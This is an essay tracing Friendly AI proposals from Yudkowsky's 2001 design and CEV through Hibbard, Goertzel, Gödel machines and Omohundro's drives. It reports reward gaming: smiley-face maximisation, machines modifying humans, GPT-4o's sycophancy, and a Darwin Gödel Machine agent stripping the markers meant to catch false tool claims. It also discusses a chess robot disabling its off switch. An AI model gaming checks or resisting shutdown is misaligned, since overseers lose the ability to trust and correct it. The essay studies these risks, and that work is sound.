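Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that is 90% sure an action is Friendly. If the action is Friendly, the programmer says so 80% of the time and wrongly calls it unFriendly once in 10,000 times. If it is unFriendly, she says so 90% of the time and wrongly approves it 1% of the time. When she calls the action unFriendly, the AI's estimate of the probability that it is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.9%. If she says nothing, the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly rises to about 95%, because she would probably have objected to an unFriendly one.

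On these figures, a single slip would mislead the AI. But after 4,000 consistent instructions, the traffic AI should be much more than 90% sure that 40 is right for the next vehicle. If it is 99.99% sure and she makes errors at the same rates, a contrary instruction leaves it about 53% sure of 40:

0.9999 × 0.0001 / (0.9999 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

It therefore has good reason to ask her which speed she meant. An AI that is unsure of its goal also benefits from staying correctable, because it expects to serve the real goal better once it knows more. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, asking the programmers raises the AI's chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 90%.

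This works only if the AI aims at something beyond the programmer's approval. In an imaginary dialogue, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it prepares to turn the universe into copies of him. When he objects, a version that wants him to be satisfied with its goals offers to rewire his brain. A better version accepts the correction but has already transformed the Midwest. The last version asks before it acts, because a ten-second delay does very little harm and prevents a disaster if it has misunderstood him.

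The programmer in the traffic office may also be wrong about which speed is safest. Suppose she types 40, as she intended, because she believes that this speed causes the fewest accidents, but 35 would cause fewer. An AI that treats her as the final authority on its goal will keep to 40.

Shaper/anchor semantics lets the AI look for the causes of her judgement. A shaper is anything that helps produce a moral belief, such as a general principle or the habit of demanding reasons. The AI finds that her instruction came from a wish to prevent accidents and a false belief about speed. It keeps the wish, corrects the belief and arrives at 35. An anchor marks a judgement that she cannot fully explain. She might dislike sending lorries past a school without being sure why, and the AI would treat her unease as a sign that there is a reason it should look for.

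Yudkowsky imagined a planet where political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so an AI could settle the dispute with data. He admitted he could not think of an interesting real issue that people argue in purely practical terms.

For disagreements about values, Yudkowsky relied on principles that most people share. If someone proposes that an AI should give half weight to the wishes of everyone whose surname begins with P, listeners ask for a reason. By offering one, even a silly one, the proposer concedes that unequal treatment needs a justification that others could accept. Yudkowsky thought that two AIs that learned such underlying principles from two different people would end up closer in outlook than their teachers. This is a hopeful guess that depends on people's deeper reasons agreeing more than their conclusions do.

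The AI must also believe that its programmers are reliable, and at first it has only their word for this. Yudkowsky acknowledged the circularity, but thought it harmless as long as the programmers really were reliable. He warned them never to exaggerate. If they claim 99% confidence in 100 statements and only 95 are true, the AI should read their "99%" as 95%. A deliberate lie about something basic would be much worse, because the AI would have to doubt even the methods they had given it for detecting lies.

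Finally, the fault might lie in the AI's design. Suppose the programmer notices her typing error and enters 40, but her code averages old instructions with new ones, so vehicle 4,145 sets off at 39.5. Her latest instruction and her reasons for it were both right. Under causal validity semantics, the AI treats its whole design as the result of what its makers intended, and a bug as something that interfered along the way. Yudkowsky compared this to typing "friendly" and seeing "frqendly" on the screen. The typist deletes the q without wondering what it means. The AI would likewise rewrite its code as the programmers should have written it. It could even give up causal validity semantics if a later researcher found a better theory.

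The principle behind this is that "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Yudkowsky saw that it leaves nothing valid if applied strictly. The AI's goals come from its programmers, whose values come partly from evolution, which began with chemicals that had no values. He answered that a principle that removes every reason to act also removes the reason to follow it. He thought the AI should instead judge each part of its philosophy by the rest, as human philosophers do, but admitted he was "slightly shaky" on the details.

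This is a sensible way to revise beliefs, but principles can support one another and still be bad. The result depends on where the AI starts, and Yudkowsky accepted that it would need some correct moral content from the beginning. The design reduces how much the programmers have to get right, but they still have to build in the AI's decision to learn from humans and correct itself.

### Individual volition and the Sysop

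For the content of the AI's goals, Yudkowsky used a working assumption he called volition-based Friendliness, in which the AI respects what each individual wants. It avoids causing unwanted pain, death or change, tries to prevent these things when it sees them, and tries to fulfil people's requests. Under this assumption, death is wrong only because somebody does not want to die. The AI could then leave many moral questions to the people they concern, though Yudkowsky still wanted it to understand everything else that matters in human ethics.

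A Friendly AI might create or become a Sysop, an operating system for all the matter in human space. Yudkowsky described it as something between a wish-granting genie and a law of physics. It would make killing, harming or altering someone without their explicit permission as impossible as breaking the conservation of momentum, but people would otherwise be free in their own territory.

He expected many people to object that no Friendly AI would take so much power. He thought humans distrust concentrated power because they evolved a tendency to abuse it, which an AI need not share. A machine could have absolute physical power and still decline to rule anyone. That is possible, but people would have no remedy if its designers had made a mistake, so the Sysop needs a far more reliable design than an AI that others can switch off.

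The Sysop also raises unavoidable hard cases about consent, because even an AI that respects volition needs someone to decide what counts as consent. Yudkowsky quoted Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which nobody can intervene without a citizen's consent, so a citizen who goes insane may suffer for tens of thousands of years, too damaged to authorise help. In the margins, he asked whether the citizen had not seen this coming and could not have authorised help in advance.

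Yudkowsky wanted the answers to rest on what humans have in common rather than on one programmer's personality. He argued that if everyone's preferences were overlaid, selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each favours a different person, while altruistic wishes would reinforce one another. He compared this to the difference between ordinary light and a laser.

He required partial rather than complete agreement. People had to agree on the AI's values at least as far as their intuitions already did, and he guessed that 95% or more would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The AI also had to be at least as trustworthy as any human who might become superintelligent instead. Any remaining disagreements had to matter much less to each person than what they would all gain.

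The first standard is very low. Nearly everyone can agree that extermination is bad, but people disagree about abortion, inheritance and how to treat animals. An operating system for human space would have to take a position on all of these. The third standard assumes that people compare their gains with what they had before. Someone who thinks a practice is murder will probably not accept it in exchange for a longer and richer life.

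### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In May 2004 Yudkowsky replaced his account of what goal a Friendly AI should have. He still thought that choosing the goal was easier than building an AI that would pursue what its programmers intended. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might cover the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. But solving this technical problem would be useless if the programmers chose a bad goal.

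Yudkowsky introduced the new goal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in an important sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. The AI extrapolates this volition by predicting what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), an AI estimates what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. If Fred wants to murder Steve but would be horrified by this once his hatred faded, his volition does not include the murder. The AI also models people growing and arguing together, because someone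 who made every decision in isolation would be a poor guide to what they would really become.

Yudkowsky named three things that make an extrapolation less reliable. Spread means the AI cannot predict what a person would want, perhaps because it depends on chance. Muddle means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

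Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, the strength of a wish counts, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a clear and strong one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. If humanity's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

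Where people diverge, the AI leaves the options open and waits for them to decide. If it cannot find any coherent answer, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

The first extrapolation was meant only to produce the next step, which might be a different method of extrapolation, a constitution, or no superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would provide emergency help and a few understandable background rules. He also hoped people would take over by direct voting once their decisions no longer conflicted so badly with their volitions.

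CEV corrects a serious fault in the 2001 plan. A system based on individual volition has to define an individual and decide how individuals may affect each other, and people might never be able to change those definitions. Yudkowsky's example was a six-month-old baby. If an AI extrapolated only what the baby wants, it might produce a kind of super-infant, because only the baby's parents have the idea that it should grow into an adult. He described himself as a former libertarian who had once ruled out even the smallest contact without consent but was no longer sure. A Sysop might have made his earlier opinion permanent. Under CEV, humanity could still choose a system based on individual volition but would not be stuck with it.

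CEV also gives the AI a more direct route to humanity's values. The 2004 proposal has the AI start with everyone, whereas in 2001 it was to start with its programmers' philosophy and work down to what people have in common. The programmers still influence the result because they choose how the AI defines and combines volitions, and Yudkowsky admitted that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

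He found an error in the new plan within two days. He had confused a procedure for choosing humanity's next step with a permanent government. His rules for balancing agreement against opposition might suit a society, but if the first AI followed them, people might need an unrealistic degree of agreement to replace them with better ones. He kept the original passage beside the correction and wrote that he might abandon the idea in 2005.

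### Whose volition counts

Yudkowsky included everyone alive in the extrapolation. He defended this by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He would tell them to extrapolate what they would think if they knew more, and to include the rest of the world, rather than write their present beliefs into it. They would want him to do the same, so he followed that advice himself.

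The argument against giving the programmers special power is persuasive, but it does not settle whose volitions should count. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, living people are the obvious choice because they can support or oppose the project. If living people would care about animals or the dead after more thought, their volitions can protect those groups. The entry also suggests that a small group with strong feelings about animals should be able to prevent cruelty to them if most people don't care much either way.

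In an unsigned comment on the same page, a reader disputes that equal weight for all living humans is the obvious choice. A rich person might prefer weights based on present influence, and someone with many children might want future generations to count. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so the reader doubts they would persuade these people not to fight. This seems right as a point about politics, because the people best placed to build the AI would have the most to lose from equal weighting, even though it may be the fairest rule.

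Another worry is that most people might still be selfish after extrapolation. Yudkowsky considered a world where 80% of people would allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. The torture would not harm that 80%, and the other 20% would be outvoted. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in advance with a bill of rights. He thought that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. The only check he would allow was a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and says yes or no.

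Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition, then checks whether the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would accept the result as a whole. If not, the AI tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everybody else if they had the power. If the contributors' extrapolated volition would reject that too, the AI shuts down. The contributors cannot rewrite the result in their own favour, but they have a veto that nobody else has. The safeguard gives up some of the equality that made CEV attractive to protect against an evil majority.

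### Whether people would agree

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect some agreement. He argued that many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which better knowledge would remove, and that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, he wrote, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. He again compared this to the light in a laser.

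More knowledge could also increase disagreement. Two people who favour a policy because they misunderstand its effects may discover, once they understand the policy, that they want different things. The proposal does not show whether more knowledge would lead to more agreement or more disagreement overall. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, and said the AI must not force an answer.

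Arbital replies that CEV needs agreement only on important things. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would want to avoid, and let them choose their own pizza toppings, on which few would agree. If a version of CEV finds no agreement even about being turned into paperclips, its designers have probably defined volition badly and should try again.

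That is reasonable for paperclips, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because designers can blame any disappointing result on the definition. They could also keep adjusting the definition until they got the outcome they wanted. Yudkowsky set a limit of three attempts, which he calculated would give the programmers about 1.6 bits (the base-two logarithm of three) of influence over the future. Arbital's entry also warns that, after repeated attempts, the version that finally passes may be the first whose flaws nobody can see.

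### Whether anyone could compute it

CEV would require an AI to predict how billions of people would change as they learned, argued and influenced one another. Yudkowsky agreed that ordinary programming could not do this, and assumed the AI would be intelligent enough to learn how. He also thought the AI could use approximations. It would not need to predict each person's vote if it could be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would favour a proposal. Rough estimates might be good enough for emergency help, though probably not for close questions.

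Very detailed predictions also raise a moral problem. If the AI simulates a person closely enough, the simulation might be conscious, and the AI would be creating and deleting people to find out what they want. Yudkowsky suggested limiting the detail, but he worried that this could bias the results or prevent the AI from starting. The limit might even affect how the AI predicted people's views about which simulations are conscious. He left the problem unresolved, writing, "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

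Even a correct CEV result would be hard to recognise. In an example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build a CEV system, check its plan and cancel it because the future contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they had refused to look, they might have missed a fault that turned their world into paperclips. The Last Judge is supposed to balance these risks by returning only a yes or no. But people in 1800 would have found much of the present shocking, so a judge who is shocked by the future still has to decide whether humanity has made moral progress or the software has failed.

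### Yudkowsky's later view

By 2004, Yudkowsky had lost confidence in the 2001 theory and wrote that his younger self had not come close to getting it right, though he could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in that early work. He later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. In the forum discussion *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a defender of the 2001 text recommends it because readers need to know the earlier proposals to understand what CEV was meant to solve.

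The Institute continued to draw on parts of CEV for years. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky referred readers to the 2004 text for his case against programming an AI with ideas its makers happen to like, such as socialism or making people happy. Yudkowsky and colleagues included a short version of extrapolation in their 2010 summary and connected it with reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together.

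By the time of the Arbital entry, CEV had become a later goal. The entry describes it as the ideal use of a superintelligence if the builders are extremely confident they can align the system with a complicated target, but as far too difficult for a first attempt. Even terms such as "know more" would require an AI that already understood what its programmers meant. According to the entry, if human-level AI was twenty years away or less, the first advanced system should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger. Rival groups could agree in advance to build CEV second.

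In 2023 Yudkowsky added a correction to the entry, which had recommended a method by Nick Bostrom in which delegates for different views bargain over a decision, and a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg had noticed that this favours anyone who sincerely wants to harm others. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Without a deal, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand the entire future in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random dictator. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

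## Rival proposals from AI researchers

CEV requires an AI that can predict what humanity would want after long reflection. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison suggested human happiness as a simpler source of values. He was one of several AI researchers who took the dangers of self-improving machines seriously but disagreed with the Singularity Institute about what to do.

### Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness

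In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected them in about thirty. Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws because applying any law takes judgement, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different behaviours and repeats those that earn a reward, so its designers determine its values by choosing what to reward.

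In Hibbard's design, engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They then build the result permanently into more powerful machines, as an emotion Hibbard called love. Human happiness rewards the behaviour that led to it, and unhappiness discourages it. The machines also learn to predict human happiness, much as investors' programs learn to predict prices, and these predictions count towards the reward.

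Hibbard noticed several ways his proposal might go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to care for each person as a mother does for each of her children. A machine rewarded for human company might force itself on people, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted its company. That is a doubtful improvement, because it gives the machine a reason to make itself hard to leave. He also thought the machine should have no interests of its own, since people would not understand its thoughts well enough to settle a conflict between its interests and theirs.

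By 2004 Hibbard had changed his design. He proposed in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* that machines should keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as the reward for getting it right. Long-term happiness would count for much more than immediate pleasure, and unhappiness for more than happiness. The machines would keep counting people who had died, at the lowest possible level of happiness, so that they had no incentive to let unhappy people die.

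Under this last rule, however, a terminally ill patient who asks to die would count as maximally unhappy from the moment of death, so the machine would have a strong reason to keep the patient alive. Yudkowsky had used almost the same case in 2001 to show why an absolute ban on killing was too crude.

### The argument over politics

Hibbard thought the details of a machine's values were political questions, and he wanted the law to require every intelligent machine to love all humans. In his May 2003 critique of the Institute's guidelines, he objected to the claims in *Creating Friendly AI* that any regulations Congress adopted would be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make AI Friendly. Hibbard replied that the brightest researchers would not own the dangerous AIs, which would run on computers costing $5 billion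 rather than $5,000.

Hibbard also made two technical criticisms. First, the Institute's definition of Friendliness required an AI to understand most of humanity in detail. Only a superintelligence could do that, so until then its programmers could choose whatever values they liked. Second, the guidelines treated intelligence as reasoning about probabilities, but Hibbard thought it depended on learning from rewards and the senses.

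Yudkowsky replied within a day. He conceded that the theory was unfinished and needed an account of how to teach the AI, but thought that a young Friendly AI should not be acting in the real world. He conceded nothing on politics, arguing that anyone skilled enough to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it fair ones, and that anyone less skilled would destroy the world by accident. He therefore described people who competed to choose the AI's values as "fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

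Yudkowsky then listed and rejected six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics, including that AIs simply amplify their users' goals, that everyone's AI improves at roughly the same rate, and that a government inspector could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it. He challenged Hibbard to name a single enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard answered that regulation was justified because unsafe AI was highly probable without it. He later drafted a regulation at the Institute's request.

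Hibbard was right about who would own the most powerful AIs. Several companies have also advanced more or less together, which fits his view better than the view that a single AI would race ahead of everyone. But Yudkowsky was right about the inspectors, because the developers of today's largest models cannot read a model's values from its design. A law requiring an AI to love everyone would therefore be very hard to enforce.

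### Would the machine make smiling faces?

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 design and asked whether a superintelligence built that way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found this absurd because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a picture of a smile from a human being.

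Yudkowsky answered that the machine's intelligence was irrelevant. He argued that a superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, but would pursue whatever its learned reward counted as happiness. Nobody would have trained it on molecular faces, because it could not make them early in its development. By the time it could, the reward from a vast number of tiny smiles would far outweigh the frowns of a few programmers.

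Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, made the argument at more length, beginning with a story he had never been able to trace to its source. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 without, and the network correctly sorted 100 photographs it had not seen. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days.

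The story may be a legend, but the mathematics behind it is sound. There are 2^65536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining sorting rules. After a million examples, 2^(2^65536 − 1,000,000) rules still fit all the examples. Some of these rules count a molecular face as a smile, and which rule the machine adopts depends on how it generalises.

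Yudkowsky argued that people reject the molecular face at once because they judge it against everything they care about, most of which never appears in the training examples. Even a perfect definition of a human smile would not be enough. A weak machine would seem to work well, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

Hibbard dropped the permanently built-in recognition but kept the general approach. He asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, keeps relearning as people change, and models what makes each person happy in the long run. The machine would combine everyone's happiness using a method, such as averaging, that gave it no reason to simply increase the population. Averaging does not quite achieve this, since adding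 people who are happier than average raises the average.

The stronger version answers the objection about molecular faces fairly well, as long as the machine keeps accepting correction. Yudkowsky thought it would only change what the machine pursued, because a machine rewarded when humans agree about what counts as happiness might mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted a more serious fault: his machine would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He thought this made the argument about smiling faces moot, but his example makes Yudkowsky's point better than the smiling faces do. The machine recognises people perfectly, measures their satisfaction correctly and still does something they would have refused beforehand. Hibbard replaced his original design with a two-stage one,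 in which the AI learns a model of the world before it begins to act on human values.

Companies now train language models in a way that resembles Hibbard's first plan. People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The trainers had rewarded approval when they wanted helpfulness, which is the kind of gap Yudkowsky described, though the result was much milder than he had feared.

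### Goertzel and learning by experiment

Ben Goertzel wanted to build a general AI before settling the theory of its ethics. In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) argued that abstract values last longer in a self-modifying mind. He believed that minds naturally organise themselves so that abstract concepts control more concrete ones. Yudkowsky had made kindness to humans his AI's top goal and derived all its other goals from it. Goertzel considered this goal too concrete for that position, and he expected an AI to overturn it after rewriting itself a few times.

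Goertzel illustrated his alternative with Novamente, the AI system he was building. It contained a "PleasureNode", a rough equivalent of the pleasure signals in a human brain. Programmers could connect it directly to what he called the easy values, because a program can measure these mathematically. They included creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns and preserving old ones that had proved useful.

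The hard values included life and the happiness of others. A young AI has no concept of either, so its programmers have nothing to attach pleasure to. Once it has formed these concepts, they are spread across much of its mind, and an engineer who tried to attach pleasure to them might alter them. Goertzel therefore preferred to have teachers raise the AI's pleasure when it was near living beings and happy people, until it came to value them.

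He admitted that all this was intuition. He said it was "anybody's guess" whether any values would survive until the AI was far beyond human control, though he thought the hard ones had "at least a prayer". That uncertainty is worrying because the values he expected to last are not about people. An AI that kept the easy values and lost the hard ones could fill the world with new and diverse patterns and have no use for humans.

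The theory also conflicts with the Institute's argument about Gandhi and the pill. By that argument, an AI that reasons like Gandhi would protect a concrete goal as carefully as an abstract one. Goertzel doubted that a real mind would be so orderly, and thought it might delete a rule or gradually reinterpret its words. Without an AI to test, neither side could show that it was right, and Goertzel took this as a reason to build some moderately intelligent ones.

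In 2008 the Institute and Goertzel's company provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, and Goertzel took the title of director of research at the Institute. The Institute later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. When Goertzel wrote about the project in 2010, critics influenced by the Institute filled the comments, and one told him that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

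His reply that October, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), is probably the clearest statement of the disagreement. Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the belief that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without a proof of its safety, or something close to one, will very probably end the human race. He could not find a careful argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises:

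- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless the AI was provably Friendly at the start, a hard takeoff would probably produce one with no respect for humanity's right to exist.

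Goertzel thought the first premise plausible but unproved. He rejected the second because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected AI to approach that level gradually. He had no strong opinion on the last premise and thought that only experiments with early AIs would help. He was more worried that malicious people would misuse those early AIs.

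Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a physical machine relies on the laws of physics, which scientists revise, and it needs a precise definition of safety, which nobody has. He also suspected that any mind able to run on a realistic amount of hardware would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

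Goertzel proposed building artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, game characters and robot servants, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from what they observed. Humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

The case for experimenting depends largely on whether early AIs give warning of how later ones will behave. If a hard takeoff can begin without notice, an experiment that looks safe may leave no chance to run another. Even in a soft takeoff, a toddler-like AI that behaves well under supervision shows little about how an adult one will behave once it no longer needs its teachers. Yudkowsky made the same objection to training AIs on smiles. But refusing to experiment also has a drawback, because a theory of AI ethics developed without AIs to study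 may describe the wrong kind of machine, as much of the Institute's early work did.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, aimed only to make a good outcome significantly more likely than not. They recommended that early self-improvement be slow and heavily involve humans, and that AI and its ethics advance gradually together. They also wanted advanced AI built soon, before computers and other infrastructure became good enough for careless groups to build it by brute force.

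AI development has largely gone the way Goertzel proposed. Companies built early general systems and studied their behaviour, and most of what researchers know about AI safety comes from those experiments. But Goertzel expected humanity to develop a solid theory first and then choose the next step together. The companies don't have that theory, and there is no shared decision about whether to continue.

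### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In 2003, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published a design for a machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. He called it the Gödel machine, after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. Schmidhuber designed it for rigorous self-improvement rather than Friendliness, but it shows what requiring a proof before every change would involve.

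The machine runs two programs. One deals with the outside world and earns rewards, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, and how rewards arise. These axioms allow it to prove theorems about its own program.

Its goal is its utility, meaning the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The searcher proposes a rewrite, which may alter any part of the software, including the searcher, and looks for a proof of this statement:

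utility of making the rewrite now > utility of continuing with the present code

If it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite. Otherwise it carries on as before.

The right-hand side is harder to exceed than it looks, because the present code would keep searching and might find a better rewrite. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. A rewrite would double its earnings but delete the proof searcher, so the machine would earn 2,000 points in total. If it waits 100 hours, it may find a rewrite that triples its earnings, for a total of 100 + 3 × 900 = 2,800 points. If it finds nothing, it can still make the first rewrite, for a total of 100 + 2 × 900 = 1,900. Waiting is better if the chance of finding the better rewrite is above one in nine.

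Schmidhuber proved that if the machine's axioms are consistent, every rewrite it makes is optimal in the sense that it should not have waited for a better one. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will find the best possible program, or any improvement at all. It also takes the utility function as given, so a Gödel machine with Hibbard's original reward could correctly prove that it should start modifying people.

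Finding the proofs is the main practical problem. Schmidhuber's search method runs every possible proof-writing program and gives shorter ones more time. If the shortest program that works is 100 bits long, the search takes about 2^100 times as long as running that program alone. Even if the program needs only one step, the search would take about 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. The machine could rewrite its search method to make it faster, but it would have to find a proof for that rewrite too.

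Some good rewrites have no proof of their value. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepted that his machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. For ordinary software, the more mundane obstacle is that whether a change will help users depends on facts about people and the world that nobody can state as axioms.

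A related difficulty arises when the machine could replace its proof searcher with a better one that uses the same axioms. Ideally, it would first prove that whatever the new searcher proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot, in general, prove this about itself. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013. A machine can approve successors that rely on weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. The Institute spent years looking for a way around this.

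### From proof to testing

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, including researchers at the company Sakana AI, replaced the proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent studies its own failures on a set of programming tasks, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system tests the new version and, if it can still edit code, adds it to an archive.

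Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive. The system is more likely to pick agents that score well and have few descendants, but a mediocre agent always has some chance of being picked. This is useful because a change with no immediate benefit may lead to a better one several steps later. A Gödel machine would have to prove such a benefit before making the change.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to compare several solutions, and a record of what they had already tried.

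This is a limited form of recursive self-improvement, since a better coder also tends to be better at editing its own code. But the agents could not change the language model they ran on, and newer models soon scored well above 50% without this search. The tests are also much weaker evidence than a proof. On 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the system can't reliably distinguish a small improvement from luck.

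The tests also could not always detect cheating. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. People found the trick by inspecting the program's work, as they had with the Eurisko rule that gave itself false credit.

Schmidhuber and colleagues published a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, in October 2025. They had found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so their system chooses which agent to modify by looking at the results of its whole family. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the procedure that generates improvements, and the agents could not change it. In March 2026 Zhang and a partly different team introduced "hyperagents", which can also rewrite this procedure. The team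 applied the method outside programming, for example to reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots.

### Omohundro's basic drives

In papers from 2007 and 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all self-improving systems would develop certain drives, whatever goals their designers gave them. By drives he meant tendencies that appear unless the designers deliberately counteract them. According to Goertzel and Pitt's list, such systems would try to be rational, protect themselves, acquire resources, preserve their utility functions and avoid counterfeit utility.

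Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. Its designers give it no goal of survival, but it cannot win games after someone unplugs it. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games and estimates a 1% chance that its owner will switch it off before the next one. Disabling the switch would then save about ten wins on average, so the robot gains if the job takes only as long as winning two games. More computers would also help it play better, and it has no reason to care who owns them.

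Omohundro argued that a system that can rewrite itself will also protect its goals, much as Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him want to kill people. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books resists an arsonist who wants to make it enjoy burning them. He allowed a few exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to make its threats or reassurances to others credible.

Counterfeit utility means raising the score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Omohundro used Eurisko's self-crediting rule as an example. He thought a system that understood itself would guard against this, because its goals concern the world and a false score would not advance them. A machine whose real goal is the score would have no such reason to guard against it, and any design based on rewards risks producing such a machine.

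All these arguments assume a rational agent, one that assigns a utility to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro defended this assumption with results from economics. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a penny for each of three swaps, leaving it with the item it started with and three cents less. An agent that can edit itself will notice such losses and remove the inconsistency. Competition should also favour systems that waste less.

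The main objection is that rationality in this sense is too weak an assumption to imply the drives. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is rational if its utility function gives a high value to histories in which it twitches, and it has no use for money or computers. The drives follow only if the system's goals concern lasting effects on the world and it plans far enough ahead for power to be useful. A chess program whose goal extends only to its next move has little reason to disable its off switch.

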